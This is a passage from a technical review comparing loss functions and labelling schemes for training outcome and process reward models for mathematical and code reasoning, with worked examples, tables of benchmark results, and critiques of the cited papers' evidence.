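Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, who developed NCA, give much the same diagnosis and report that NCA clearly beats DPO in mathematics and code. Two people worked on both papers, so this is not independent support. The NCA loss for a pair is

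$$\mathcal{L}_{NCA}=-\log\sigma(r_c)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_c)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_r)$$

The first term raises the correct solution's reward and the second limits it. Their sum is lowest at r_c = log 2 (about 0.69), so it is always above its minimum when a correct solution has a negative reward.

Other groups have seen the same fall in the probability of preferred answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four papers in which DPO tended to hurt performance on mathematics and reasoning. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that, of the preferred answers whose probability fell in the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept losing probability in the next three. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that the lost probability shifts to answers unlike those in the training data.

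The cause is less clear. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes this to the certainty of the preferences. If a correct solution always beats an incorrect one, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when the difference in rewards is infinite, which requires driving the incorrect solution's probability to zero however large β is. Correct and incorrect solutions share much of their wording, so this can also damage correct ones. An identical opening, such as the first three steps of A and B, cancels in the DPO loss, so the damage would have to come from similar text after the two diverge. This account and the one by Yuan and colleagues both predict falling rewards for correct solutions, so the three-algorithm comparison can't distinguish between them.

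Raising the probability of preferred answers does not reliably improve a model either. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained 7- and 35-billion-parameter models, mostly on chat data, and measured how often the models' answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's. This win rate did not rise steadily with the probability of the preferred answers, and pushing that probability too high could lower it. The result does not refute Yuan and colleagues, who expect the absolute level to matter for reasoning rather than chat.

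This finding also does not transfer directly to reward models. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so a policy that makes correct solutions less likely will produce other outputs more often. A reward model with a numerical output has no such constraint, and if all its scores fall by 5, its ranking of solutions does not change. The case for controlling absolute scores in a reward model therefore has to come from experiments with reward models.

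### Adding the absolute-reward term

Yuan and colleagues trained a reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, on the Bradley-Terry loss plus an absolute-reward term that they call L_DR:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{BT}+\mathcal{L}_{DR},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{DR}=-\log\sigma(r_c)-\log\sigma(-r_r)$$

The new term falls as the correct solution's score rises and as the incorrect solution's score drops, whatever the gap between them. The table shows three pairs of scores with the same gap.

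| Correct | Incorrect | L_BT | L_DR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.127 | 1.362 | 1.489 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.127 | 0.627 | 0.753 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.127 | 1.362 | 1.489 |

In the last row, the correct solution contributes 1.313 to L_DR and the incorrect one only 0.049, so L_DR acts almost entirely to raise the correct solution's score. In the first row, it acts almost entirely to lower the incorrect solution's score.

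L_DR is not a new kind of loss. Let p = σ(r) be the predicted probability that a solution is correct, and let its label z be 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Binary cross-entropy, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes as the common choice for outcome reward models with right-or-wrong labels, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}=-\big[z\log p+(1-z)\log(1-p)\big]$$

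Since 1 − σ(r) = σ(−r), the cross-entropy losses of the two solutions in a pair sum to L_DR. The Eurus objective therefore combines the usual loss for chat reward models with the usual loss for outcome reward models.

The two parts overlap. Because

$$(1+e^{-r_c})(1+e^{r_r})=1+e^{-r_c}+e^{r_r}+e^{r_r-r_c}\;\ge\;1+e^{-(r_c-r_r)},$$

taking logarithms shows that L_DR is always at least as large as L_BT. A model that drives L_DR to zero also drives L_BT to zero, but the reverse does not hold.

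A simpler way to fix the constant is to penalise pairs whose scores do not sum to zero. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) does this by training a mathematics reward model on L_BT + λ(r_c + r_r)². The penalty is zero for scores of 1 and −1, and 16λ for the other two rows of the table. It works only on pairs, whereas cross-entropy can also use a single labelled solution.

### What the ablation supports

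Eurus-RM-7B started from the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter policy. It was trained on the 220,000 UltraInteract pairs, another 240,000 made by matching correct and incorrect attempts from different turns, 340,000 from UltraFeedback, and 3,000 from a safety dataset, UltraSafety. Training applied L_DR only to the UltraInteract pairs.

The table compares the full loss with versions that leave out one part. In RewardBench and AutoJ, the reward model picks the better of two answers. The last four rows give the percentage of problems solved when the reward model picks one of 16 answers generated by a separate model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python tasks.

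| Test | Full loss | Without L_DR | Without L_BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 87.0 | 77.5 | 84.2 |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 65.3 | 59.9 | 58.5 |
| AutoJ, overall | 64.5 | 65.0 | 65.6 |
| AutoJ, mathematics | 62.5 | 59.7 | 66.7 |
| Best of 16, HumanEval | 47.0 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Best of 16, MBPP | 43.9 | 42.1 | 40.1 |
| Best of 16, GSM8K | 57.3 | 56.3 | 57.8 |
| Best of 16, MATH | 17.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |

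L_DR adds 9.5 points on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, the strongest result in its favour. But the full loss comes last on AutoJ overall, and cross-entropy alone does best on AutoJ's mathematics questions. When the models choose among 16 answers, the full loss averages 41.4% over the four sets, compared with 41.3% without L_DR.

The RewardBench result is also uncertain. Dropping the 3,000 safety pairs, 0.4% of the data, lowered the reasoning score from 87.0 to 81.7, more than half the effect of dropping L_DR. Safety examples have no obvious bearing on mathematics or code, so this drop suggests that scores vary a lot between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs to check this. The RewardBench averages for the two runs with less data also appear to be swapped. The table gives 73.3 without UltraSafety and 78.0 without both UltraSafety and UltraFeedback, but the individual scores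 average 78.0 and 73.3 respectively.

The term also changes the balance between datasets. When both scores are zero, L_BT and L_DR have equally large gradients with respect to each score, so adding L_DR doubles the initial influence of the reasoning pairs relative to the chat pairs. Whether doubling the weight of the reasoning pairs instead would work equally well was not tested.

RewardBench is a poor guide to choosing among sampled solutions. According to *AceMath* (2024), its mathematics pairs set a correct solution written by a person against an incorrect one by GPT-4. Starling-RM-34B, which is about five times larger than Eurus-RM-7B, outscored it on RewardBench's reasoning pairs with 90.3. But on MATH, Starling did worse than picking at random. With 2 answers to choose from, it was right 6.5% of the time, compared with 11.5% for a random choice, and with 16 it was right 7.7% of the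 time, compared with 8.5%.

Eurus-RM-7B did much better at this task. With 16 answers per problem, it beat majority voting on HumanEval (47.0% to 40.9%), MBPP (43.9% to 37.1%) and GSM8K (57.3% to 52.8%), and narrowly on MATH (17.3% to 16.8%). At least one answer was right for 35.5% of the MATH problems, so it chose a wrong answer for about half of those. UltraInteract draws on the GSM8K and MATH training sets, so the results on those two benchmarks are weak evidence of how the model performs on unfamiliar problems.

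On HumanEval, accuracy fell from 47.6% with 8 answers to 47.0% with 16. The set has 164 problems, so the drop amounts to one problem, which is far too little to show over-optimisation. Starling did better than Eurus with 2, 4 and 8 answers but worse with 16.

Eurus-RM-7B did less well on a later test, *RM-Bench* (2024), which checks whether reward models can detect subtle errors when the style of the answers varies. Guessing gives 50%. Eurus scored 60.2% on mathematics and 56.9% on code, but only 40.2% overall on the hard comparisons, where style favours the wrong answer. *RM-R1* (2025) reports results on the same test for a general-purpose reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. Training on reasoning pairs with L_DR did not give Eurus a clear advantage over it. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss, because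 the base models differ and, according to *AceMath*, half of the Skywork training data was mathematics. Later reward models that write out their reasoning before judging did much better, and one reached 90.5% on mathematics.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that Bradley-Terry models in mathematics rely on substitutes for correctness, such as how detailed a solution is. The RM-Bench results are consistent with this. An absolute-reward term cannot fix the problem by itself, because a model can use the same stylistic cue to score correct solutions above zero and incorrect ones below.

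### Dropping the comparison

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, question whether training needs pairs. A reward model used to choose answers only needs to rank them correctly, which they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same ranking, so the model does not need to predict winning probabilities accurately. They instead label the winner of each comparison as positive and the loser as negative, train an ordinary classifier on individual answers, and use its output as the score.

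They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs on chat data, with six base models. They used existing reward models in place of human annotators, which let them control how many labels were wrong. They judged each trained model by the quality of the answer it picked from 500. Classification did better overall and its performance fell less as the error rate rose, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

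It is unclear how far this applies to reasoning. In chat, the classifier's labels are rough because a winning answer only had to beat one other answer and may still be poor. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is correct whatever it is compared with, which should help classification. Labelling errors also affect pairs differently when each solution has its own label. A single wrong label produces a pair of two correct or two incorrect solutions, and the order is reversed only if both labels are wrong.

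Sun and colleagues also found that comparing answers to *different* questions improved both methods, mainly when the answers to a single question were similar in quality. For mathematics, such a pair could combine a correct solution to one problem with an incorrect solution to another. These pairs would also fix how scores compare across problems, because adding a different constant to each problem's scores would change the difference between the paired scores. Only a constant added to the scores for all problems would still cancel.

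### Ranking several solutions at once

*AceMath* provides the most direct comparison on mathematics. Its training data have six solutions for each of about 356,000 problems. With k correct solutions and 6 − k incorrect ones, the loss averages over every correct-incorrect pair:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{k(6-k)}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{incorrect}}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

*AceMath* takes its loss formula from the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024). Both call it a listwise loss, but it is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to each pair of correct and incorrect solutions in a group. Suppose two correct solutions score 2 and 0, and four incorrect ones score 1, −1, −1 and −1. Only one of the eight pairs is in the wrong order, because the correct solution scores 0 and the incorrect one scores 1. That pair contributes 1.313 of the total loss of 2.712, almost half, so training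 corrects it more strongly than any other pair.

The reward models were then tested on problems from seven test sets. For each problem, they chose among 8 solutions drawn at random from a pool written by eight language models. At 7 billion parameters, the grouped loss scored 67.41%. Training on separate pairs gave comparable accuracy but took 3.7 times as long, because the model reprocessed each solution for every pair containing it. Cross-entropy and squared error both scored lower, but all four losses were within 0.62 points of each other. At 72 billion parameters, the grouped loss scored 69.53% and cross-entropy 68.66%. Moving to the larger model therefore raised accuracy by about two points, compared with less than one from choosing a better loss.

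The grouped loss probably did slightly better because cross-entropy can reward a shortcut. If most solutions to easy problems are right and most solutions to hard ones are wrong, a model can lower its cross-entropy just by judging how hard the problem is, which doesn't help it choose between solutions to the same problem. A pairwise loss doesn't reward this shortcut, because any part of the score that depends only on the problem cancels. The cross-entropy in the Eurus objective doesn't reward it either, since each pair has one correct and one incorrect solution, and a score that depends only on the problem can do no better than zero for both. *AceMath* also aimed for a balanced number of correct and incorrect solutions per problem, which may explain why cross-entropy did nearly as well.

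True ranking losses depend on the order of the whole list. *TPO* (2024) compared several on mathematics and got the best results from LambdaLoss, which averaged 54.4% with one 7-billion-parameter model, against 51.6% for a standard listwise loss. But *TPO* trained a policy on ranked solutions, and as with DPO, what helps a policy may not help a reward model. Labels that only mark solutions right or wrong also provide no order among the correct ones.

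### Graded and ordinal scores

Some labels have more than two levels, such as the proof grades used for *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Regression fits the score to the grade by minimising squared error. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing this error also lowers an upper bound on how often the model misorders pairs, so fitting absolute grades does not conflict with ranking.

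*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that the correct solution wins is the chance that its rating is higher:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sum_{s}p_c(s)\sum_{t<s}p_r(t)$$

If the model rates solutions from 1 to 3, and gives those ratings probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the correct solution and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the incorrect one, the correct solution gets the higher rating with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63. The loss is −log 0.63, or 0.462. Unlike a single score, a spread of probabilities can also show that the model is unsure. Bradley-Terry is a special case in which every solution's rating has a continuous distribution of one fixed shape.

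Even on a bounded scale, comparisons alone don't fully determine what a rating means, because adding a constant to both ratings can leave the loss unchanged. For example, rating a pair 3 and 2 with certainty gives the same loss as rating it 2 and 1 with certainty. The method therefore adds a second stage that uses labels of good, normal or bad to tie parts of the scale to absolute quality.

On a benchmark where one answer in each pair is verifiably correct, the 32-billion-parameter ordinal model chose correctly 66.1% of the time, or 67.3% with the quality labels. A 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model scored 66.7%. The base models differ, but these scores show no large advantage for the ordinal model on correctness. Its gains were mostly on more general tests of preference.

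### Choosing a loss

The choice of loss depends partly on the labels available. When people or models can only pick the better of two solutions, the pairwise loss is the natural one. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses it to compare reasoning quality on the grounds that absolute scores are unreliable. When experts give grades, regression or an ordinal model keeps information that a right-or-wrong label would lose.

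Most mathematics and code data have right-or-wrong labels, which suit either kind of loss. For scores used only to choose among solutions to the same problem, the grouped Bradley-Terry loss has the best direct evidence, though its advantage is small. It provides no training signal on problems where the sampled solutions are all right or all wrong, and *AceMath* discards those problems. Cross-entropy can use them, which matters for hard problems that the policy almost never solves.

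Cross-entropy is the better choice when the level of a score matters, as in weighted voting or deciding whether to trust any of the sampled solutions. The combined Eurus objective is reasonable when one reward model has to handle both chat and reasoning, because L_BT can use chat preferences while L_DR fixes the zero point for reasoning. For reasoning alone, cross-entropy on balanced pairs may work just as well. None of these losses shows the model where a solution went wrong, which requires labels on individual steps.

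## Training on step labels

A step's score can represent whether the step is correct, which human labels record, or the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, which rollout labels estimate. Developers have to choose between the two before they choose a loss, because this choice determines which labels they need and how they should combine the scores.

An equation from *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) shows the difference between a step's correctness and its chance of success. The task is to find all values of x for which x = √(11 − 2x) + 4. Subtracting 4 and squaring both sides is a correct step. It leads to x² − 6x + 5 = 0, whose roots are 5 and 1, but only 5 satisfies the original equation. If a policy finishes the solution ten times from the squared equation, and six times answers "5 and 1" without checking the roots, the squaring step scores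 1 for correctness and 0.4 for success. Correctness depends only on the text, but the chance of success also depends on the policy and would rise to 1 if the policy always checked the roots.

Finding faulty reasoning requires scores for whether each step is correct. For search and reinforcement learning, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that a step's score should instead reflect how much it helps reach the correct final answer, since a policy may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way. In their survey, Zheng and colleagues describe a reward model, BiRM, that both judges whether the steps so far are correct and estimates the chance of future success.

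### Predicting the first error

Human labels such as PRM800K's usually stop at the first wrong step, and the standard loss for them is cross-entropy at each labelled step. If p_t is the model's score for step t and z is the position of the first wrong step, the loss for a faulty solution is

$$\mathcal{L}_{step}=-\sum_{t<z}\log p_t-\log(1-p_z)$$

For a correct solution, the loss is the sum of −log p_t over all the steps. Solution B to the fraction problem had scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.05 up to and including its first error, which gives a loss of 0.102.

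Another objective maximises the probability that the model gives to the true position of the first error. Let p_t be the probability that step t is correct if all the earlier steps are. The chain rule of probability then gives

$$P(\text{first error at }z)=(1-p_z)\prod_{t<z}p_t$$

For solution B this is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.903, and −log 0.903 is again 0.102. Taking the logarithm of the formula shows that the two objectives are identical.

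The network scores each step using the problem and all the earlier steps, and the cross-entropy loss is the exact likelihood of the first error's position, with no assumption that errors are independent. This answers Li and Li's objection, repeated in later papers, that cross-entropy treats each step independently. The loss no longer equals this likelihood if training continues past the first error. The *Math-Shepherd* data mark every later step as wrong, including steps that follow correctly from the mistake, so a model trained on all of them partly learns to repeat its earlier prediction.

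A model can also output a probability for each possible position directly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains such a model without step labels, teaching it to choose positions that a scoring function rates highly. The training needs an added term that rewards uncertainty. When that term was too weak, the model became almost certain of its positions within 400 training steps, and the paper warns that it may have learned spurious patterns in the scoring function.

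Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose conditional reward modelling, which starts from the same chain rule. Let S be the product of p_t over all T steps, the probability that the whole solution is correct. The losses for correct and faulty solutions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{correct}=-\log S,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{faulty}=-\log(1-S)-\log\Big[(1-p_z)\prod_{t<z}p_t\Big]$$

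The loss is ordinary cross-entropy up to the first error, plus the term −log(1 − S), which rewards the model for predicting that a faulty solution contains an error somewhere. This extra term is never larger than the term for the error's position, because an error at step z is one way a solution can be faulty. For solution B, with a score of 0.10 for the final step, S is 0.005 and the extra term adds 0.005 to the loss. Any advantage over plain cross-entropy must therefore come mostly from solutions that the model does not yet classify confidently, from leaving out the steps after the first error, or from the way the method combines scores.

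The method also assumes that the two meanings of a step score are the same. It defines a wrong state as one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer, and it treats every solution with a right answer as free of errors. This assumption fails for solutions in which an error is later corrected, and for the many Omni-MATH solutions in which experts found a wrong step before a right answer.

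Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained reward models on the *Math-Shepherd* data and compared them on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, and on the 500 MATH problems that Lightman and colleagues kept for testing. They used two base models and five sample sizes from 8 to 128. Conditional reward modelling beat the standard step classifier in 16 of the 20 comparisons. With 128 samples on MATH, it scored 56.6% against the classifier's 54.6% with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and 50.6% against 47.6% with Llama 3.1 8B. In a beam search, which repeatedly extends the best-scoring partial solutions, conditional reward modelling raised MATH accuracy at 100 samples by 5.0 and 3.9 points for two Qwen mathematics models, but by only 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

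In an ablation from the same paper, removing the term for the error's position left the model with only right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions. Accuracy with 128 samples fell from 56.6% to 38.2%, below the 49.2% of an ordinary outcome reward model. Supplying the error's position for 10% of the data recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

### Predicting the chance of success

A model can fit its score r to the soft labels y from rollouts with squared error or with cross-entropy:

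$$\mathcal{L}_{MSE}=(r-y)^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{CE}=-y\log r-(1-y)\log(1-r)$$

Both losses are lowest, on average, when r equals the true success rate, so using either one assumes that the model should predict this rate. Cross-entropy corrects confident mistakes more strongly. Suppose the label y is 0.75 and the model gives the step a score r of 0.01. If the score comes from a logistic function, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to that function's input is r − y, or −0.74. The gradient of squared error is 2(r − y)r(1 − r), or about −0.015, which is about 50 times smaller. A model trained with squared error can therefore stay confidently wrong for longer.

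Li and Li compared cross-entropy and squared-error losses on hard labels of 0 and 1, using the same base model and data for both. When the trained models chose among 128 solutions to each MATH problem, cross-entropy did better for all three policies, by 1.8 to 3.6 points.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, change the label instead. Under the standard training objective described earlier, the optimal policy weights each complete solution by the exponential of its reward, so the matching reward for a partial solution is the logarithm of an average of exponentials. If a fraction y of the continuations succeed, this works out as

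$$r=\frac{1}{\eta}\log\big(1-y+y\,e^{\eta}\big)$$

Here η is the inverse of β, the strength of the KL penalty. The formula assumes that the continuations come from the starting model, which makes the label easy to compute. The table shows the label's values for 16 continuations, the number used in the paper.

| Successes out of 16 | Soft label | η = 2 | η = 10 | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
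| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1 |

The entropy-regularised label approaches the soft label as η goes to 0 and the hard label as η grows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tuned η separately for each labelling model and chose 2 for a Mistral model and 10 for a DeepSeek model. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 260,000 solutions from each and report best-of-N gains over existing process reward models of 1% on GSM8K and 2 to 3% on MATH.

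The source of this gain is unclear. The label always rises with the success rate, so it puts steps in the same order whatever the value of η. The paper scores each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so the choice of solution depends only on that order. A perfect predictor of the new labels would therefore choose the same solutions as a perfect predictor of the soft labels. The gain must come from how imperfect models learn from noisy labels, for instance because a larger η separates a step with one success more clearly from a step with none.

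### Ranking steps by value

Li and Li train the model to rank the steps of a solution by their value Q, which they define as the log-odds that an ideal policy will reach the right answer from that step. They assume that after a correct step the policy will probably write another correct step, and that it succeeds more often from correct steps than from wrong ones. They use these assumptions to derive how Q should change along a solution.

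The chance of success before a step is the average of the chances after a correct step and after a wrong one, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the next step will be correct with probability 0.9, and the chance of success is 0.8 after a correct step and 0.1 after a wrong one. The chance before the step is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A correct step raises it slightly to 0.8, and a wrong step cuts it to 0.1. Values should therefore rise slowly through the correct steps and drop sharply at the first error. However, the derivation treats all correct next steps as equally promising, and a correct step towards a dead end would lower the chance of success.

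Let c_1, c_2 and so on be the correct steps of a solution, in order, C the set of them and W the set of wrong steps. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{rank}=-\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t=0}^{|C|}\log\frac{e^{Q_{c_t}}}{\sum_{q=0}^{t}e^{Q_{c_q}}+\sum_{w\in W}e^{Q_w+\zeta}}$$

The loss trains the model to score each correct step above the correct steps before it, and above every wrong step by a margin that ζ controls. The term for t = 0 represents the problem before any steps. Its value is fixed at 0, which gives the scores an absolute level that the Bradley-Terry loss lacks. For example, with ζ = 2, two correct steps with values of 1 and 2 and a wrong step with a value of −3 give a loss of 0.58. If the wrong step's value rises to 1, the loss rises to 3.33.

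For their main comparison, Li and Li trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek mathematics model on the *Math-Shepherd* data with each loss. The table gives accuracy on the 500 MATH problems when each reward model chose among 128 solutions from each of three policies.

| Policy | Cross-entropy | Ranking, ζ = 2 | Ranking, ζ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 42.0% | 41.2% | 44.6% |
| MuggleMath-13B | 37.0% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
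| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 39.8% | 51.4% | 47.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 11.6 points, from 39.8% with cross-entropy to 51.4% with ranking, is the largest in its results. The gap is that large partly because cross-entropy got worse as the number of Llama solutions grew, falling from 43.6% with 8 solutions. For the other two policies, the result depends on the margin ζ, and ranking with ζ = 2 did slightly worse than cross-entropy. In a beam search, ranking beat cross-entropy by about 5 points with each of two policies.

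Zhang, Shan and colleagues tested the ranking loss as a baseline and found much less support for it. On the same training data, with different base models, ranking beat the step classifier in 10 of the 20 best-of-N comparisons, lost in 9 and tied in one. It did consistently better on GSM-Plus with the Qwen model and consistently worse with the Llama model. The advantage of ranking therefore does not seem to hold reliably across base models.

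Li and Li also show the scores for one faulty solution to the equation at the start of this section. Its fourth step has a sign error.

| Step | Cross-entropy | Ranking, as a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Subtract 4 | 0.916 | 0.424 |
| 2. Square both sides | 0.882 | 0.487 |
| 3. Expand | 0.848 | 0.482 |
| 4. Subtract 11 (sign error) | 0.628 | 0.004 |
| 5. Subtract 2x | 0.584 | 0.004 |
| 6. Factor | 0.489 | 0.002 |
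| 7. Answer "5 and 1" | 0.399 | 0.001 |

Both models' scores fall most at the fourth step, where the error is. A threshold of 0.5 would catch the error only with the ranking model, where it would also reject the first three steps, which are correct. That model's loss trains the order of the values and the gaps between them, so the converted scores are not reliable probabilities.

### Rewarding progress

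A step that follows a promising start can have a high chance of success without contributing anything. Setlur and colleagues therefore score a step by its advantage, the change in the chance of success that it brings:

$$A_t=V_t-V_{t-1}$$

V_t is the chance of success after step t. A step that raises it from 0.5 to 0.7 has an advantage of +0.2, and one that only restates the problem has an advantage of about 0.

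The difference matters most when a search can keep only a few partial solutions. Suppose one step lowers a partial solution's chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, while another step raises a second solution's chance from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by value favours the first solution, even though its latest step made it worse. Setlur and colleagues use the score V + αA, where V is the value after the step and A is the change the step made. With α = 0.5, the first solution scores 0.525 and the second scores 0.60, so the search keeps the second.

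"Rewarding Progress" also argues that the advantage should come from a model other than the policy being trained, called the prover. In reinforcement learning, adding the policy's own advantages gives the same updates as rewarding only the final answer, because standard algorithms already compute them. The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong, because one that almost never succeeds gives every step an advantage near 0, and so does one that succeeds from any step.

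A simple way to adjust the prover's strength is to let the policy make K attempts and count a success if any is right, which raises the chance of success from V to 1 − (1 − V)^K. If a step raises V from 0.2 to 0.3, the advantage is 0.10 with one attempt, 0.17 with 4 and less than 0.001 with 32. In the experiments with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 4 attempts worked best. A weaker prover sometimes worked better than a stronger one. For the 27-billion-parameter policy, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 27-billion-parameter model itself.

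Setlur and colleagues use an existing loss, cross-entropy on soft labels, to train a model, then subtract its predictions for successive steps to estimate the advantage. Subtraction increases the noise. With the 20 rollouts per step they used, the measured difference between true success rates of 0.5 and 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.15, compared with a true advantage of 0.2. The trained model can average out some of this noise across similar steps.

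On MATH problems, beam search was eight times as compute-efficient with the combined score as with the value alone. This is the closest comparison with plain cross-entropy. The paper's better-known result, an accuracy gain of more than 8%, compares beam search with best-of-N using an outcome reward model, so it also includes the benefit of searching step by step. In reinforcement learning, policies trained with the combined reward were over 7% more accurate than those trained with outcome rewards alone. When the team used a strong prover's value instead of its advantage as the reward, the policy learned only to rephrase the question.

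Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, estimate progress without rollouts. Their label measures how much a step s changes a language model's probabilities for the right answer a\* and for M plausible wrong answers a_m to the question x:

$$r=\log\frac{p(a^*\mid x,s)}{p(a^*\mid x)}-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(a_m\mid x,s)}{p(a_m\mid x)}$$

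In the fraction problem, suppose a step doubles the probability of the answer 14, from 0.2 to 0.4, and halves that of the wrong answer 7, from 0.3 to 0.15. The label is log 2 + log 2, or 1.39. A step that starts from the same probabilities but lowers that of 14 to 0.05 and raises that of 7 to 0.6 gets −2.08. The method rescales these numbers to between 0 and 1 and uses them as soft labels for cross-entropy. It assumes that the labelling model's immediate guess at the answer reflects the quality of the reasoning. That assumption is weakest in early steps, when many steps remain before the answer, so one version of the method uses rollouts for the first step.

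Lee and colleagues used Qwen3-8B-Base to label the same 80,000 solutions in four ways, then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each set of labels with cross-entropy. Their advantage labels add a prover's progress to the rollout success rate, as in Setlur and colleagues' combined score. *PRMBench* tests whether a model detects nine kinds of flaw in a step.

| Step labels | *ProcessBench* F1 | *PRMBench* | Labelling time |
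|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout success rate | 27.7 | 38.8 | 1.00 |
| Success rate plus advantage | 36.6 | 49.6 | 1.17 |
| Mutual information | 34.6 | 58.8 | 0.16 |
| Mutual information, rollouts for step 1 | 36.8 | 60.7 | 0.30 |

Both measures of progress clearly beat the plain success rate. On *ProcessBench*, the advantage labels did better than mutual information alone and about as well as mutual information with rollouts for the first step, so the main benefit of mutual information there is that it takes less compute. Mutual information improved F1 by 14 points on grade-school problems but by less than one point on problems from MATH. In best-of-N on Omni-MATH, it scored 15.2%, compared with 13.6% for the success rate.

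The method depends on the wrong answers. When Lee and colleagues used only the change in the right answer's probability, the resulting reward model was slightly worse than chance at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

### Combining step scores

The rules for combining step scores, called aggregation rules, can disagree, as the table shows for two four-step solutions.

| Rule | Steps 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.90 | Steps 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | Preferred |
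|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.80 | Uneven solution |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.80 | Even solution |
| Product | 0.31 | 0.41 | Even solution |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.80 | Even solution |

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the right rule is to multiply the scores, as Lightman and colleagues do and as conditional reward modelling does. However, the product shrinks as steps are added, even if the solution is sound. Five steps at 0.98 give 0.90, but twenty give 0.67. The minimum avoids this because it uses only the lowest step score. It also suits models trained with the ranking loss, whose scores have a meaningful order but cannot sensibly be multiplied.

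If each score is the chance of eventual success, a solution should be judged by the score of its last step, which already takes account of everything before it. In the uneven solution, a rise from 0.40 to 0.90 would then mean that the policy had recovered from a difficulty. Using the minimum or the product would underrate such solutions. A correct solution to a hard problem might have success rates of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0, which give a minimum of 0.3 and a product of 0.12 although the answer is certain to be right. Setlur and colleagues accordingly choose among finished solutions by their final predicted value.

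A step's advantage is the change it makes to the chance of success, and the advantages of a solution's steps should be added to score it. The intermediate values cancel, so the sum is the final chance of success minus the starting one. All solutions to a problem start from the same chance, so the sum ranks them exactly as the chance of success after the last step does.

The mean is harder to justify, whether step scores are probabilities of correctness or of success, because many good steps can outweigh a fatal one. Nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 average 0.86, so they score higher than ten steps at 0.85. Lee and colleagues use the mean for their mutual-information scores, which are not probabilities of either kind.

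Many published systems combine step scores using a rule that doesn't match what the scores mean. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, for example, train on labels derived from success rates but take the minimum step score as the score for the whole solution. Taking the minimum is easier to defend with hard rollout labels when every step after the first failure counts as wrong, as in the *Math-Shepherd* data, because the scores then behave more like judgements of correctness.

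### Choosing an objective

| Available labels | Intended use | Objective | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the first error, from people or a model judge | Finding errors; best-of-N | Cross-entropy up to the first error | Product, or minimum if solution lengths vary widely |
| Hard rollout labels | Best-of-N | Cross-entropy; ranking if there is data for tuning the margin | Minimum |
| Soft rollout labels | Search over partial solutions; training a policy | Cross-entropy on soft labels, with advantage from a separate prover | Last step for finished solutions |
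| Known answers, but too little compute for rollouts | Finding errors; best-of-N | Cross-entropy on mutual-information labels | Mean, as in the published tests |

Cross-entropy appears in every row because most of the newer methods keep it and change either the labels or how the scores are used. The evidence for replacing it in best-of-N is modest and inconsistent. The evidence for alternatives is stronger in step-by-step search, where the ranking, advantage and conditional methods all outperformed plain step scores, though mostly in tests by their own developers.

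In reinforcement learning, a policy can exploit the way step rewards add up, so some methods credit a solution only with its lowest step reward.

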